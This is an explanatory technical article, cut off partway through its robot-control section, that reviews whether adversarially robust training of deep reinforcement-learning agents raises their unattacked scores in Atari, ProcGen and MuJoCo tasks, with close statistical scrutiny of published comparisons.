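# Why robust training sometimes raises a reinforcement-learning agent's score when nothing attacks it

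## Background: clean reward, disturbed observations and robust training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the screen of a video game or the joint angles of a simulated robot, and chooses an action. The environment returns a number, the reward, and moves to its next state. Agents built on neural networks play many Atari games well and make simulated robots walk and run, but small changes to their observations can make them fail. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained an agent that won every test game of Pong by 21 points to nil. When they altered each pixel of its screen by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, it lost every game by the same score.

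Robust training is the usual way to protect an agent against disturbed observations. Developers either disturb the agent's observations while it learns or penalise it for reacting to small changes in them. They expected this protection to reduce the agent's clean reward, the total it earns when nothing disturbs its observations, and it often does. Yet in some Atari games and simulated robot tasks, a robustly trained agent earns more clean reward than a standard agent, which is trained for reward alone. In a few tests, an agent has scored higher under attack than without one.

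### Decision processes and value

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule $p(s'|s,a)$ for the probability of each next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Training aims at a high discounted return,

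$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value function adds a first action:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

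In an ordinary decision process some policy achieves the highest value from every state at once. Its action values $Q^*$ obey the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

so an agent that knew $Q^*$ could play perfectly by taking the action with the highest value. Published scores usually leave the discount out. They add up the rewards of a whole episode, meaning one game or one attempt at walking, so the number in a results table can be far larger than the discounted return that training maximises. An agent that earns 1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode scores 1,000, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ its discounted return from the start is only about 100.

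### How DQN and PPO learn

A deep Q-network, or DQN, learns an approximation to $Q^*$. In the original version, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, the network receives the last four screens and outputs one estimate for each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, so that it keeps exploring. It stores each step in a memory, draws random batches from that memory, and adjusts its weights $\theta$ to shrink

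$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2 ,$$

where $\theta^-$ is an earlier copy of the weights. The difference inside the brackets is the Bellman error. Only the ranking of the estimates decides what the finished agent does, so where two actions have nearly equal estimates, a tiny change in the pixels can switch the choice.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. For a simulated robot the policy network outputs the centre of a bell-shaped distribution over movements, and the agent samples from it. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and a second network's estimate of $V(s)$ helps to compute the advantage $\hat A_t$, a measure of how much better an action turned out than expected. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy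 Optimization Algorithms*, limited the size of each update by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-c, 1+c)\,\hat A_t)\big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With $c = 0.2$, the setting that did best in their tests, an action gains nothing further once its probability has risen by a fifth. After several passes over the batch the agent gathers fresh experience with the new policy. PPO therefore climbs in small steps from wherever it happens to start, on data that its own earlier behaviour produced, and nothing guarantees that it ends at the best policy.

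### Observation attacks

Zhang and colleagues extended the decision process to cover disturbed observations and named the result the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An observation attack is a map $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a nearby state $\nu(s)$. The agent acts on what it sees, with probabilities $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, while the environment carries on from the true $s$. A car with a faulty position reading is a real-world case: the road has not moved, but the car steers as if it were somewhere else. In their experiments the permitted states are

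$$B(s) = \{\hat s : \|\hat s - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

so no single component of the observation may change by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. For Atari they set $\epsilon$ to 1/255 of a pixel's range. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they allowed 0.075 on rescaled sensor readings.

A toy example in the same paper shows how much clean and attacked returns can differ. It has three states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.99$. The best ordinary policy collects a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 100. An attacker who can show the agent any state in place of the true one can make that policy choose wrongly every time, which reduces its return to 0. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability in every state earns 50, half the best clean return, with or without the attacker, because its choices don't depend on the observed state.

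In a real task the attacker has to search for a harmful disturbance, and the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool for image classifiers. The attacker picks a loss $L$ to increase, works out how each input component affects it, moves every component a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, and pulls the result back inside the budget:

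$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B(s)}\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^k)\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues attacked their Atari agents with ten such steps per frame. A game screen has no correct label for the attacker to push the agent away from, as an image does in classification, so the common "untargeted" attack pushes the agent away from its preferred action. For robots with continuous movements, Zhang and colleagues' maximal action difference attack looks for the observation that most changes the agent's distribution over actions. Neither attack checks whether the new action is worse.

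### Two ways to train for robustness

One approach leaves the agent's experience clean and adds a smoothness penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{standard}} + \lambda \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

Here $D$ measures how far the agent's behaviour at a nearby observation departs from its behaviour at the true one, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. For DQN, Zhang and colleagues penalise the agent when another action's estimate at the nearby observation overtakes, or nearly overtakes, that of the preferred action. For PPO, they penalise the distance between the average movements at the two observations. They justify the penalty with a theorem that the return an agent can lose to the strongest attack is at most a constant times the largest change in its action probabilities between the true observation and a nearby one. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant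 is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, although a whole return cannot exceed 100 times that reward. The theorem therefore gives a reason for the penalty but hardly a usable guarantee, and it does not limit the penalty's effect on clean reward.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a related method, RADIAL, which trains on a weighted average of the standard loss and a loss computed for the worst case within the budget. They describe the weight as a trade-off between standard and robust performance. RADIAL and some of Zhang and colleagues' agents use mathematical bounds on the network's outputs. The same kind of bound yields the action certification rate, the share of time steps at which no disturbance within the budget can change the agent's action.

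The other approach attacks the agent while it gathers experience, so that it learns from the consequences of the actions it takes when misled. Early versions often failed outright. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent on half of its training steps in Hopper, its clean reward was 174, compared with 3,168 for the standard agent. The strict version, full adversarial training, trains the policy against the strongest attack on it. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) used this method to train working and much more robust agents in four simulated robot tasks, but clean return fell by 32 to 72 per cent.

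### Why researchers expected a cost

Part of the reason is that the goal changes. Standard training seeks $\max_\pi V^\pi(s)$, while full adversarial training seeks $\max_\pi \min_\nu V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$, where $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy acting on attacked observations. The best policy for the standard goal has, by definition, the highest clean return, so a policy chosen for any other goal can at most equal it. Penalties raise the same worry, because they make the agent optimize for steady actions as well as reward. But this argument assumes that standard training finds the best policy, which it can't have done if a robustly trained agent really earns more clean return.

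Experiments with image classifiers suggested the same thing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2 per cent of undisturbed images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3 per cent after training on attacked ones. Their smaller networks could learn from undisturbed images, but when trained on attacked ones they sometimes learned only to give the same answer every time. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger collection, and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust.

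Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can come from the data itself. In their example, one strong feature predicts the label 95 per cent of the time, and many other features are each weakly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy, but a small shift in each of them reverses the average. Any classifier that is at least 99 per cent accurate on clean data is then at most 19 per cent accurate under attack, however much data it trains on. They also found that training on attacked images raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially of handwritten digits, because the disturbances acted as extra data and kept the network from fitting accidents of a small sample. So even among classifiers, robust training tends to lower clean accuracy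 but does not always do so, and a reinforcement-learning agent differs from a classifier in an important way because its policy determines what data it sees next.

### Two separate observations

Two different results are described as robustness "helping". In one, a robustly trained agent outscores a separately trained standard agent on clean input, as Zhang and colleagues first reported for a simulated humanoid. The two agents have different weights and training histories, so the explanation must lie in training. For instance, robust training may produce a smooth policy that also happens to earn more reward, or it may lead the search to a better solution.

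In the other case, a single trained agent scores more when something disturbs its input than when nothing does. Its weights are fixed, so only its actions during the test can differ. The strongest possible attack could never raise the score, because the attacker can always leave the observation alone. A real rise therefore means that the attack was not the strongest one and that the agent's undisturbed choices could have been better. Oikarinen and colleagues saw such rises in several games and explained them in much the same way, noting that an attack only changes the agent's actions and that the original actions were not necessarily the best.

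An explanation of one result may not apply to the other. If no disturbance within the budget changes an agent's action, an attack within that budget could not change its score, except by chance. Robust training might still be the reason for the agent's high clean score.

### Variation over episodes and over training runs

A trained agent's score varies from episode to episode because starting positions and other details are random. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures this spread. The standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent measurements, measures the uncertainty in their average, and it shrinks as $n$ grows even if the spread stays the same. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the usual approximate 95 per cent interval for the average as $\mu \pm 1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\mu$ is the measured average and $n$ is the number of independent training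 runs.

Many robustness papers report variation across episodes rather than across training runs. Zhang and colleagues' standard PPO agent for Hopper averaged 3,168 over 50 episodes with a standard deviation of 542, which gives a standard error of about 77 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3,020 to 3,320. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested standard PPO in Hopper over 50 episodes and reported an average of 2,741 with a standard error of 126, which gives an interval of roughly 2,490 to 2,990. The intervals do not overlap, although the algorithm and the task are the same. Oikarinen and colleagues trained for about twice as long, which may explain some of the gap, but neither interval includes the variation between training runs.

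Chance differences between training runs can be large. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained identically configured agents 100 times per task. In one task, where a simulated body has to stand up, PPO's returns ranged from about 200 to about 900 across runs. In another, about 30 per cent of PPO runs failed. DQN also varied widely in some Atari games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 training runs per task were typical. When they compared two sets of runs of the same algorithm on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, median scores could differ by 20 per cent even with 100 runs in each set.

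To show that robust training raises clean reward, researchers therefore need to train enough agents by each method. Running a thousand more episodes with one agent from each method would only show which of those two agents is better. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by training PPO agents at least 15 times per task with and without their penalty and plotting the spread of results. Many episodes with a single agent are enough to show that an attack raised that agent's score. Researchers need further training runs only to find out whether other agents would respond in the same way.

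## Score comparisons in Atari and other video games

Most of the video-game evidence comes from four Atari games. In Pong the agent plays table tennis and can win by at most 21 points. In Freeway it guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point for each crossing. In BankHeist it drives through a maze robbing banks, and in RoadRunner it runs along a road collecting seed while a coyote chases it. Researchers have compared standard DQN agents in these games with agents trained with three robust methods, SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN. Without attacks, the robust agents usually earned about the same reward as the standard agents or less. RADIAL-DQN scored 1.8 per cent higher than the standard agent in BankHeist, but it also trained for longer.

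### Bounds on a network's outputs

All three methods use mathematical bounds on how far a disturbance within the budget could move the network's outputs. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, carries a range of values through the network one layer at a time. Suppose each input $x_j$ to a neuron lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, and the neuron adds the inputs with weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$. Its output is largest when the inputs with positive weights sit at their upper limits and those with negative weights at their lower limits:

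$$\overline z = b + \sum_{w_j>0} w_j u_j + \sum_{w_j<0} w_j l_j .$$

Swapping $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the lower bound. Networks of this kind then replace negative values with zero, and the same replacement applies to both bounds.

The true output always lies inside the final range, but the range is often much too wide. For example, a network that copies one input $x$ into two neurons and outputs their difference always outputs zero. But if $x$ can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, interval bound propagation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, because it treats the two copies as if they varied independently. A penalty based on such bounds also punishes changes in behaviour that no disturbance could cause, so it may restrict the agent more than robustness requires.

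Zhang and colleagues considered these simple bounds too inaccurate for stable training, so they used a tighter but slower calculation for SA-DQN. Oikarinen and colleagues built RADIAL-DQN on the simple bounds. On their hardware, it took 17 hours to train, including the initial standard training, compared with 35 hours for SA-DQN. When they tried SA-DQN with the simple bounds in BankHeist, the agent scored zero.

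### The SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN losses

For each stored state $s$, let $a^*$ be the action with the highest estimate at the true observation. SA-DQN's smoothness penalty is

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

The term in square brackets is another action's lead over $a^*$ at a disturbed observation $\hat s$, and it is negative when $a^*$ is ahead. The two inner maxima find the observation within the budget and the other action that make this lead largest. The outer maximum keeps the penalty from falling below $-c$, where $c$ is a positive constant. Once $a^*$ leads every other action by at least $c$ at every permitted observation, the penalty stays at $-c$ and no longer affects training. A penalty that levels off like this is called a hinge. Zhang and colleagues gave it a small weight, between 0.005 and 0.02.

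In RADIAL-DQN's weighted average, Oikarinen and colleagues gave the standard loss a weight of 0.8. The rest goes to an adversarial loss, which measures how far the ranges for different actions overlap:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y D_y \max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 D_y\big)\Big],\qquad D_y=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took, $y$ runs over the actions, and $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ are upper and lower bounds. $D_y$ is the amount by which the value of $a$ exceeds that of $y$ on the undisturbed screen. As a multiplier, it makes an overlap matter more when switching from $a$ to $y$ would lose more value. Inside the bracket, $\tfrac12 D_y$ is a safety margin, so the two ranges have to stay apart by half the undisturbed difference.

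Suppose the estimates for $a$ and $y$ are 5 and 3, and a disturbance can move each by up to 0.6. The lower bound for $a$ is 4.4 and the upper bound for $y$ is 3.6, so no disturbance can reverse their order. But the ranges are only 0.8 apart and the required margin is 1, so the loss is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the estimate for $y$ is 4.9 instead, a disturbance can reverse the order, but the loss is only 0.1 × 1.15 = 0.115 because the agent would lose little by switching.

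SA-DQN makes no such allowance for near-ties. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, it requires the preferred action's estimate to lead by 1, regardless of the undisturbed difference. Both groups clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 during training, so the returns from different actions often differ by much less than 1. For example, receiving a reward of 1 one step later reduces the discounted return by only 0.01. The network then has to raise its estimate for the preferred action or lower the others to meet the requirement, which moves the estimates away from the returns they should predict.

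Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, argued that steady actions are not enough. Their example is an agent walking home past a bomb. Even a slight change in its movements could be disastrous, while an agent on another route could stray a little without harm. Their method, WocaR-DQN, trains three networks. The first learns ordinary action values. The second estimates the return under the worst attack, using the target

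$$r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q^{\text{wst}}(s',a'),$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that a disturbance might make the agent choose in the next state. Interval bounds supply this set. An action belongs to it if the action's upper bound exceeds the lower bound of every other action.

The third network chooses the agent's moves and learns from both kinds of value. It also receives SA-DQN's penalty, multiplied by the difference between the best and worst action values in each state. In Pong, this multiplier is large when the ball is near the agent's paddle and small when the choice of action hardly matters. The penalty therefore applies mostly to states where a wrong move loses a lot of reward. The worst-attack values may still reduce clean reward, because they steer the agent away from risky routes that earn high reward when nothing disturbs its observations.

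### Clean scores in four Atari games

Oikarinen and colleagues reported the following clean scores, with standard errors.

| Game | Standard DQN | RADIAL-DQN | SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 ± 5.7 | 1,349.5 ± 1.7 | 1,237.6 ± 1.7 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 ± 973 | 44,495 ± 1,165 | 45,870 ± 1,380 |
| Freeway | 33.9 ± 0.07 | 33.2 ± 0.19 | 30.0 ± 0.0 |
| Pong | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 21.0 ± 0.0 |

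All three agents reach the maximum score in Pong, so robust training cannot raise it there. For the other games, the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. In BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN leads by 24 points with a standard error of $\sqrt{5.7^2+1.7^2}\approx 6$, or about four standard errors. Chance differences between episodes would rarely produce a lead that large. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN leads by 1,105 points and SA-DQN by 2,480, but these leads are about 0.7 and 1.5 standard errors, and chance could easily produce either.

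The losses are clearer than most of the gains. In Freeway, RADIAL-DQN scores about 3.5 standard errors below the standard agent. SA-DQN scores 12 per cent less than the standard agent in Freeway and 7 per cent less in BankHeist, and both differences are far larger than their standard errors.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe each figure as an average of "20 runs", which almost certainly means 20 episodes played by one agent rather than 20 separately trained agents. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) uses the same released models and lists the same BankHeist averages and errors as results over 20 episodes. The four standard errors in BankHeist are therefore good evidence about the two agents tested, but they don't account for variation between training runs.

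Oikarinen and colleagues also applied RADIAL to A3C, an algorithm in which several copies of the agent play at once and train a shared policy. In BankHeist, the robust agent scored 1,036.5 and the standard one 1,109.0, a loss of about 2.3 standard errors. RADIAL had raised the BankHeist score with DQN, but it did not do so with A3C. In RoadRunner, the robust agent scored 405 points higher out of more than 34,000, a gain of about a third of a standard error.

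### Differences in training time and settings

RADIAL-DQN's agents trained for 10.5 million steps, while the standard agents they were compared with trained for only 6 million. Oikarinen and colleagues took the standard agents that Zhang and colleagues had released and trained them for a further 4.5 million steps with the RADIAL loss. They chose this starting point so that any difference would come from the robust training, but the extra steps could also have contributed. A fairer comparison would give the standard agents another 4.5 million steps with their ordinary loss.

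The extra time could matter because the standard agents had trained only briefly. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 6 million frames to save computing time, but noted that most DQN papers use 20 million and warned that their clean scores might be lower as a result. An agent stopped early may well improve with almost any further training.

The settings differed too, most of all in BankHeist. Zhang and colleagues could not get DQN to learn that game reliably within 6 million steps, so they reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, to 0.00001. Oikarinen and colleagues used 0.000125, more than twelve times as high, and drew 128 stored steps for each update, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 32. The one clear gain in the table comes from an agent that trained longer, with a higher learning rate and larger batches, as well as with a robust loss, and the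 comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

SA-DQN agents trained for the same 6 million steps as the standard agents. Zhang and colleagues left out the penalty for the first 1.5 million steps, raised the perturbation budget gradually over the next 4 million, and kept it at 1/255 for the last 500,000. SA-DQN earned less clean reward than the standard agents in BankHeist and Freeway, and more only in RoadRunner, where Zhang and colleagues had changed another setting. DQN gets its training targets from an older copy of the network, which they normally refreshed every 2,000 steps. In RoadRunner alone, they refreshed it every 32,000 steps for SA-DQN because this helped SA-DQN converge in the short time available.

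Reward clipping further complicates the RoadRunner scores. An agent trained on clipped rewards receives a reward of 1 for an item whether it is worth 100 points or 1,000. The published scores use the game's own points, which is why they run to tens of thousands, so the policy that earns the most clipped reward may not have the highest published score. A robustly trained agent could therefore outscore a standard one by happening to collect items worth more points, even if it earned no more clipped reward.

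### Other scores for the same methods

Later comparisons do not repeat the BankHeist gain. Liang and colleagues reported average clean scores over 50 episodes of 1,308 for standard DQN, 1,245 for SA-DQN, 1,220 for WocaR-DQN and 1,178 for RADIAL-DQN. RADIAL-DQN had previously scored 24 points above the standard agent, but here it scored 130 below. Liang and colleagues gave all agents 6 million frames of training, so RADIAL-DQN no longer had a head start. That may explain the reversal, but chance differences between training runs might also explain it. Their standard and SA-DQN figures match, after rounding, those Zhang and colleagues had already published, so the comparison probably mixes old agents with new ones.

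SA-DQN's lead in RoadRunner also disappears in other reported scores. Zhang and colleagues measured SA-DQN at 44,638 over 50 episodes (standard deviation 7,367), while Liang and colleagues list the standard agent at 45,527 (standard deviation 4,894). This puts SA-DQN 889 points behind, or about 0.7 standard errors. The standard agent's score here differs by more than 2,000 points from its score in Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison, a difference almost as large as SA-DQN's apparent gain. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of SA-DQN that found the worst observation with attacks instead of mathematical bounds, and it scored only 34,032 in RoadRunner.

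Wu and Vorobeychik's results roughly show how much robust agents vary between training runs. They trained agents on a curriculum, starting with a small perturbation budget and raising it in steps of 1/255. In one version, they ran the whole procedure three times from the released RADIAL-DQN agent, and the resulting agents scored 1,285.5, 1,272.0 and 1,344.5 in BankHeist. Three agents trained against a single budget of 5/255 scored 1,200.0, 1,217.0 and 778.5. Even the narrower of these spreads, about 72 points, is three times RADIAL-DQN's lead over the standard agent.

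Of the 25 robust BankHeist agents that Wu and Vorobeychik trained, three scored above the standard agent's 1,325.5 and none reached RADIAL-DQN's 1,349.5. These agents faced perturbations several times larger than 1/255, which may have lowered their clean scores. But many also trained for much longer. Three went through 12 stages of 4.5 million frames each, about 54 million in all, and two of those still scored below the standard agent. So extra training does not guarantee a higher clean score, at least when the perturbation budget keeps rising.

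Wu and Vorobeychik's results in the other games are more favourable to robust training. In Freeway, three agents from one version of the curriculum all scored 34.0, level with the standard agent's 33.9, so robustness does not require the lower scores that RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN got in that game. In RoadRunner, an agent from a simpler version of the curriculum scored 47,925 with a standard error of 1,123. That is 4,535 points, or about three standard errors, above the standard agent in their table, and a larger gain than RADIAL-DQN or SA-DQN achieved. But this agent also had additional training, and Wu and Vorobeychik started it from a different standard agent because that gave better results. They also reported the best agent that appeared along the curriculum, and picking the best of several tends to raise the reported score even when the method has no effect.

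Cruder ways of making agents robust lowered clean scores much more. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents while attacking half of their frames, and clean scores fell to 1,126 in BankHeist, 25.4 in Freeway, 10.1 in Pong and 22,944 in RoadRunner. They also quote results for an earlier method in which a second network learns to imitate a DQN agent robustly. It scored 12,107 in RoadRunner and 239 in BankHeist, where its score was less than a fifth of the standard agent's. The methods that score about as well as standard DQN are the more successful of those that have been tried.

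### How the form of the penalty affects clean reward

Small changes to RADIAL-DQN's loss had much larger effects than the 24-point gain. Oikarinen and colleagues varied the safety margin, which is normally half of the undisturbed difference $D_y$. The fraction has to be below 1, because a margin equal to $D_y$ would be possible only if disturbances had no effect. They also tried a symmetric version of the loss, which penalises overlaps with actions that have higher estimates than the one taken, as well as those with lower estimates. The usual version does not penalise an overlap if the agent took the action with the lowest estimate, as it sometimes does while exploring.

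| Version of RADIAL-DQN | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|
| Margin 0.25 | 1,347.5 | 20,385 |
| Margin 0.5 (the usual setting) | 1,349.5 | 44,495 |
| Margin 0.75 | 896 | 4,870 |
| Margin 0.5, symmetric loss | 1,325 | 34,905 |

A margin of 0.75 reduced the clean score by about a third in BankHeist and by almost nine-tenths in RoadRunner. The agents' scores were then exactly the same under every attack Oikarinen and colleagues tried. They think the requirement was too strict and the agent fell back on a simple policy with a lower reward. Such an agent is perfectly robust because it hardly uses its observations. It resembles the random policy in Zhang and colleagues' toy example.

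The other rows are harder to interpret. Each version appears to have been trained only once, so chance may account for part of the difference between the RoadRunner scores of 20,385 and 44,495. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the 0.5 margin at the outset for simplicity, not for its high score, and kept it because it worked.

RADIAL-DQN also had two further variations. The first used tighter bounds in place of interval bound propagation and scored 1,337.5 in BankHeist and 34.0 in Freeway, but only 35,240 in RoadRunner. The second replaced the overlap loss with an upper bound on the ordinary DQN loss under disturbance. Its average was below the standard agent's in all four games, with scores of only 9.9 in Pong and 21.75 in Freeway. Including the four in the table, three of the six versions of RADIAL-DQN beat the standard agent in BankHeist. This makes a single lucky training run a less likely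 explanation of the original gain, but the extra training that RADIAL-DQN agents received as part of the usual procedure could still explain it.

SA-DQN's fixed margin may have lowered its score in Freeway, where it scored 30.0 and the standard agent scored 33.9. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that requiring a margin of 1 distorts the agent's value estimates. In one episode, they found that SA-DQN's estimates were consistently higher than the discounted reward it went on to collect, and more so than RADIAL-DQN's, which fits this argument. It remains uncertain whether the distortion lowered the score, because if every action's estimate is too high by the same amount, the actions' ranking and the agent's behaviour stay the same. To show that it did, researchers would need to find states in which the distortion made the agent rank the wrong action first.

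### Whether robust training prevents overfitting

A learning system overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples that do not help with new ones. Robust training might prevent this, because an agent that ignores tiny details of the screen has fewer accidental details to learn. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers that had few training examples. Atari games are poorly suited to testing for this effect, because researchers train and test their agents on the same games. ProcGen, a set of video games with levels generated by a program, is more suitable because researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

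Oikarinen and colleagues trained standard PPO and RADIAL-PPO agents on 200 levels of each of three ProcGen games. They tested each agent for 1,000 episodes on the training levels and 1,000 on the full range of levels, most of them new to the agent. The standard errors range from 0.11 to 0.33.

| Game | Standard, training levels | RADIAL, training levels | Standard, new levels | RADIAL, new levels |
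|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 30.20 | 28.03 | 26.09 | 26.08 |
| CoinRun | 8.31 | 7.12 | 6.65 | 6.66 |
| Jumper | 8.69 | 6.59 | 4.22 | 3.85 |

The drop in reward from training levels to new ones is smaller for RADIAL-PPO than for the standard agent in all three games. In FruitBot, it is 1.95 points compared with 4.11. The drop is smaller only because RADIAL-PPO did worse on the training levels. On new levels it equalled the standard agent in two games and was somewhat behind in the third, so any reduction in overfitting brought no extra reward. Both agents trained for 25 million steps, and RADIAL-PPO spent the first 2.5 million on the standard loss. Without a head start, RADIAL-PPO did not raise the unattacked score in any of the three games.

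These tests made each agent take its most probable action every time. When Oikarinen and colleagues instead let the agents pick actions at random according to their probabilities, RADIAL-PPO fell behind the standard agent on new levels in all three games: 22.18 to 24.63 in FruitBot, 7.14 to 7.99 in CoinRun and 5.52 to 5.84 in Jumper. The FruitBot and CoinRun differences are more than four standard errors.

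Oikarinen and colleagues also varied the number of training levels in FruitBot. RADIAL-PPO kept up with standard PPO on new levels except when it had only 10 levels to train on. If robust training mainly stopped an agent from memorising its levels, we would expect the opposite, because it should help most when there are very few of them.

CoinRun is a weak test of the idea. Wu and Vorobeychik wrote that they left the game out of their experiments because it has "an optimal action" that earns about as much as RADIAL-PPO at any perturbation budget. An agent that mostly repeats one action cannot memorise levels, and attacks will rarely change what it does. RADIAL-PPO's small drop in score on new levels and its resistance to attack in CoinRun may therefore reflect a very simple policy.

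Wu and Vorobeychik's own method did much better in FruitBot. They trained PPO agents on disturbed screens instead of using mathematical bounds. Their representative agent trained at a single perturbation budget scored 31.14 on training levels and 28.26 on new ones, compared with 30.20 and 26.09 for standard PPO. The gain on new levels is about five standard errors. They trained 15 robust FruitBot agents, with and without a curriculum, of which 12 beat the standard agent on training levels and 14 on new ones. This is the strongest evidence from these video games that robust training can raise scores when nothing attacks the agent.

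Even so, the comparison has two of the weaknesses that affect the Atari results. All 15 agents are compared with the same standard agent, which Oikarinen and colleagues released. If that agent came from an unlucky training run, all 15 comparisons would exaggerate the gain. The six curriculum agents also started from an already trained agent and trained for at least 50 million more steps, twice the standard agent's entire training. The other nine probably had a head start too, since Wu and Vorobeychik describe those agents' training as a special case of the same procedure. Comparing the agents with a standard PPO agent trained for an equal number of steps would show how much of the gain comes from robustness.

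If the FruitBot gain is real, reduced overfitting could explain part of it, because the representative agent improved by 2.2 points on new levels but by only 0.9 on its training levels. Jumper shows more clearly the pattern one would expect from agents that memorise less. All nine agents trained at a single perturbation budget scored lower than the standard agent on training levels but higher on new ones, where they averaged 4.53 against its 4.22.

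The difference in Jumper is small, however. It is less than two standard errors once the uncertainty in the standard agent's score is included, and all nine comparisons share that uncertainty. Without any robust training, the standard agent's score on new levels rose from 4.22 to 5.84 when it was tested choosing its actions at random according to their probabilities. That increase is about five times as large as the difference from robust training.

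Liang and colleagues cite work by Korkmaz, who pointed out that agents trained to resist small pixel changes may still be sensitive to new kinds of disturbance in the picture. This weakness would not lower an agent's clean score, but it counts against the idea that robust training raises clean scores by helping agents interpret the screen better in general.

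## Score comparisons in simulated robot control

Robust training has produced larger gains and larger losses in simulated robot tasks than in Atari. Zhang and colleagues were the first to stress that a penalty against observation attacks could raise clean reward. Their penalised agents earned 21 to 26 per cent more than a standard agent on a simulated humanoid task, and the advantage held when they repeated the training at least 15 times with each method. Most other gains in robot tasks come from comparing one agent per method, and several shrink or disappear when the standard agent is stronger. In HalfCheetah, agents trained with similar methods earned 15 to 49 per cent less than standard ones.

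The tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent reads the robot's joint angles and speeds and decides how hard to drive each joint. In most tasks, the goal is to move the robot forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid has a torso, two arms and two legs. In InvertedPendulum, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Reacher, it moves an arm to a target. Reacher scores are negative, so scores closer to zero are better.

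### The SA-PPO and SA-DDPG penalties

SA-PPO is PPO with Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty. With $\mu(s)$ for the average movement and $\Sigma$ for the spread around it, which is the same for every observation, the penalty is

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's probability distribution over movements differs between the true observation and the worst nearby one. Zhang and colleagues' theorem about lost return instead uses total variation distance, which is hard to compute for most distributions. This distance is never more than the square root of half the divergence, so a small penalty keeps it small too.

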